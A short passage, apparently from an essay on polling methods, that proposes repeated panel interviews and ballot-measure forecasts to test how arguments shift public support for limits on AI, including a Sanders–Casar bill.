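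Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show who changes their mind, and Annenberg has shown that this is practical. Researchers could ask them about a particular limit twice before presenting any arguments, and again a month after presenting them. The last interview matters because an argument might lower support for an hour and then be forgotten, whereas a real campaign would keep repeating it.

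Respondents would still know that their answers don't decide anything. Pollsters asking about the Sanders–Casar bill could partly address this by truthfully telling respondents that their members of Congress will be sent the results before any vote on it. The best check would be to run all these versions in a state with an AI measure on its ballot, publish a forecast from each before the campaign starts, and see which comes closest to the result.
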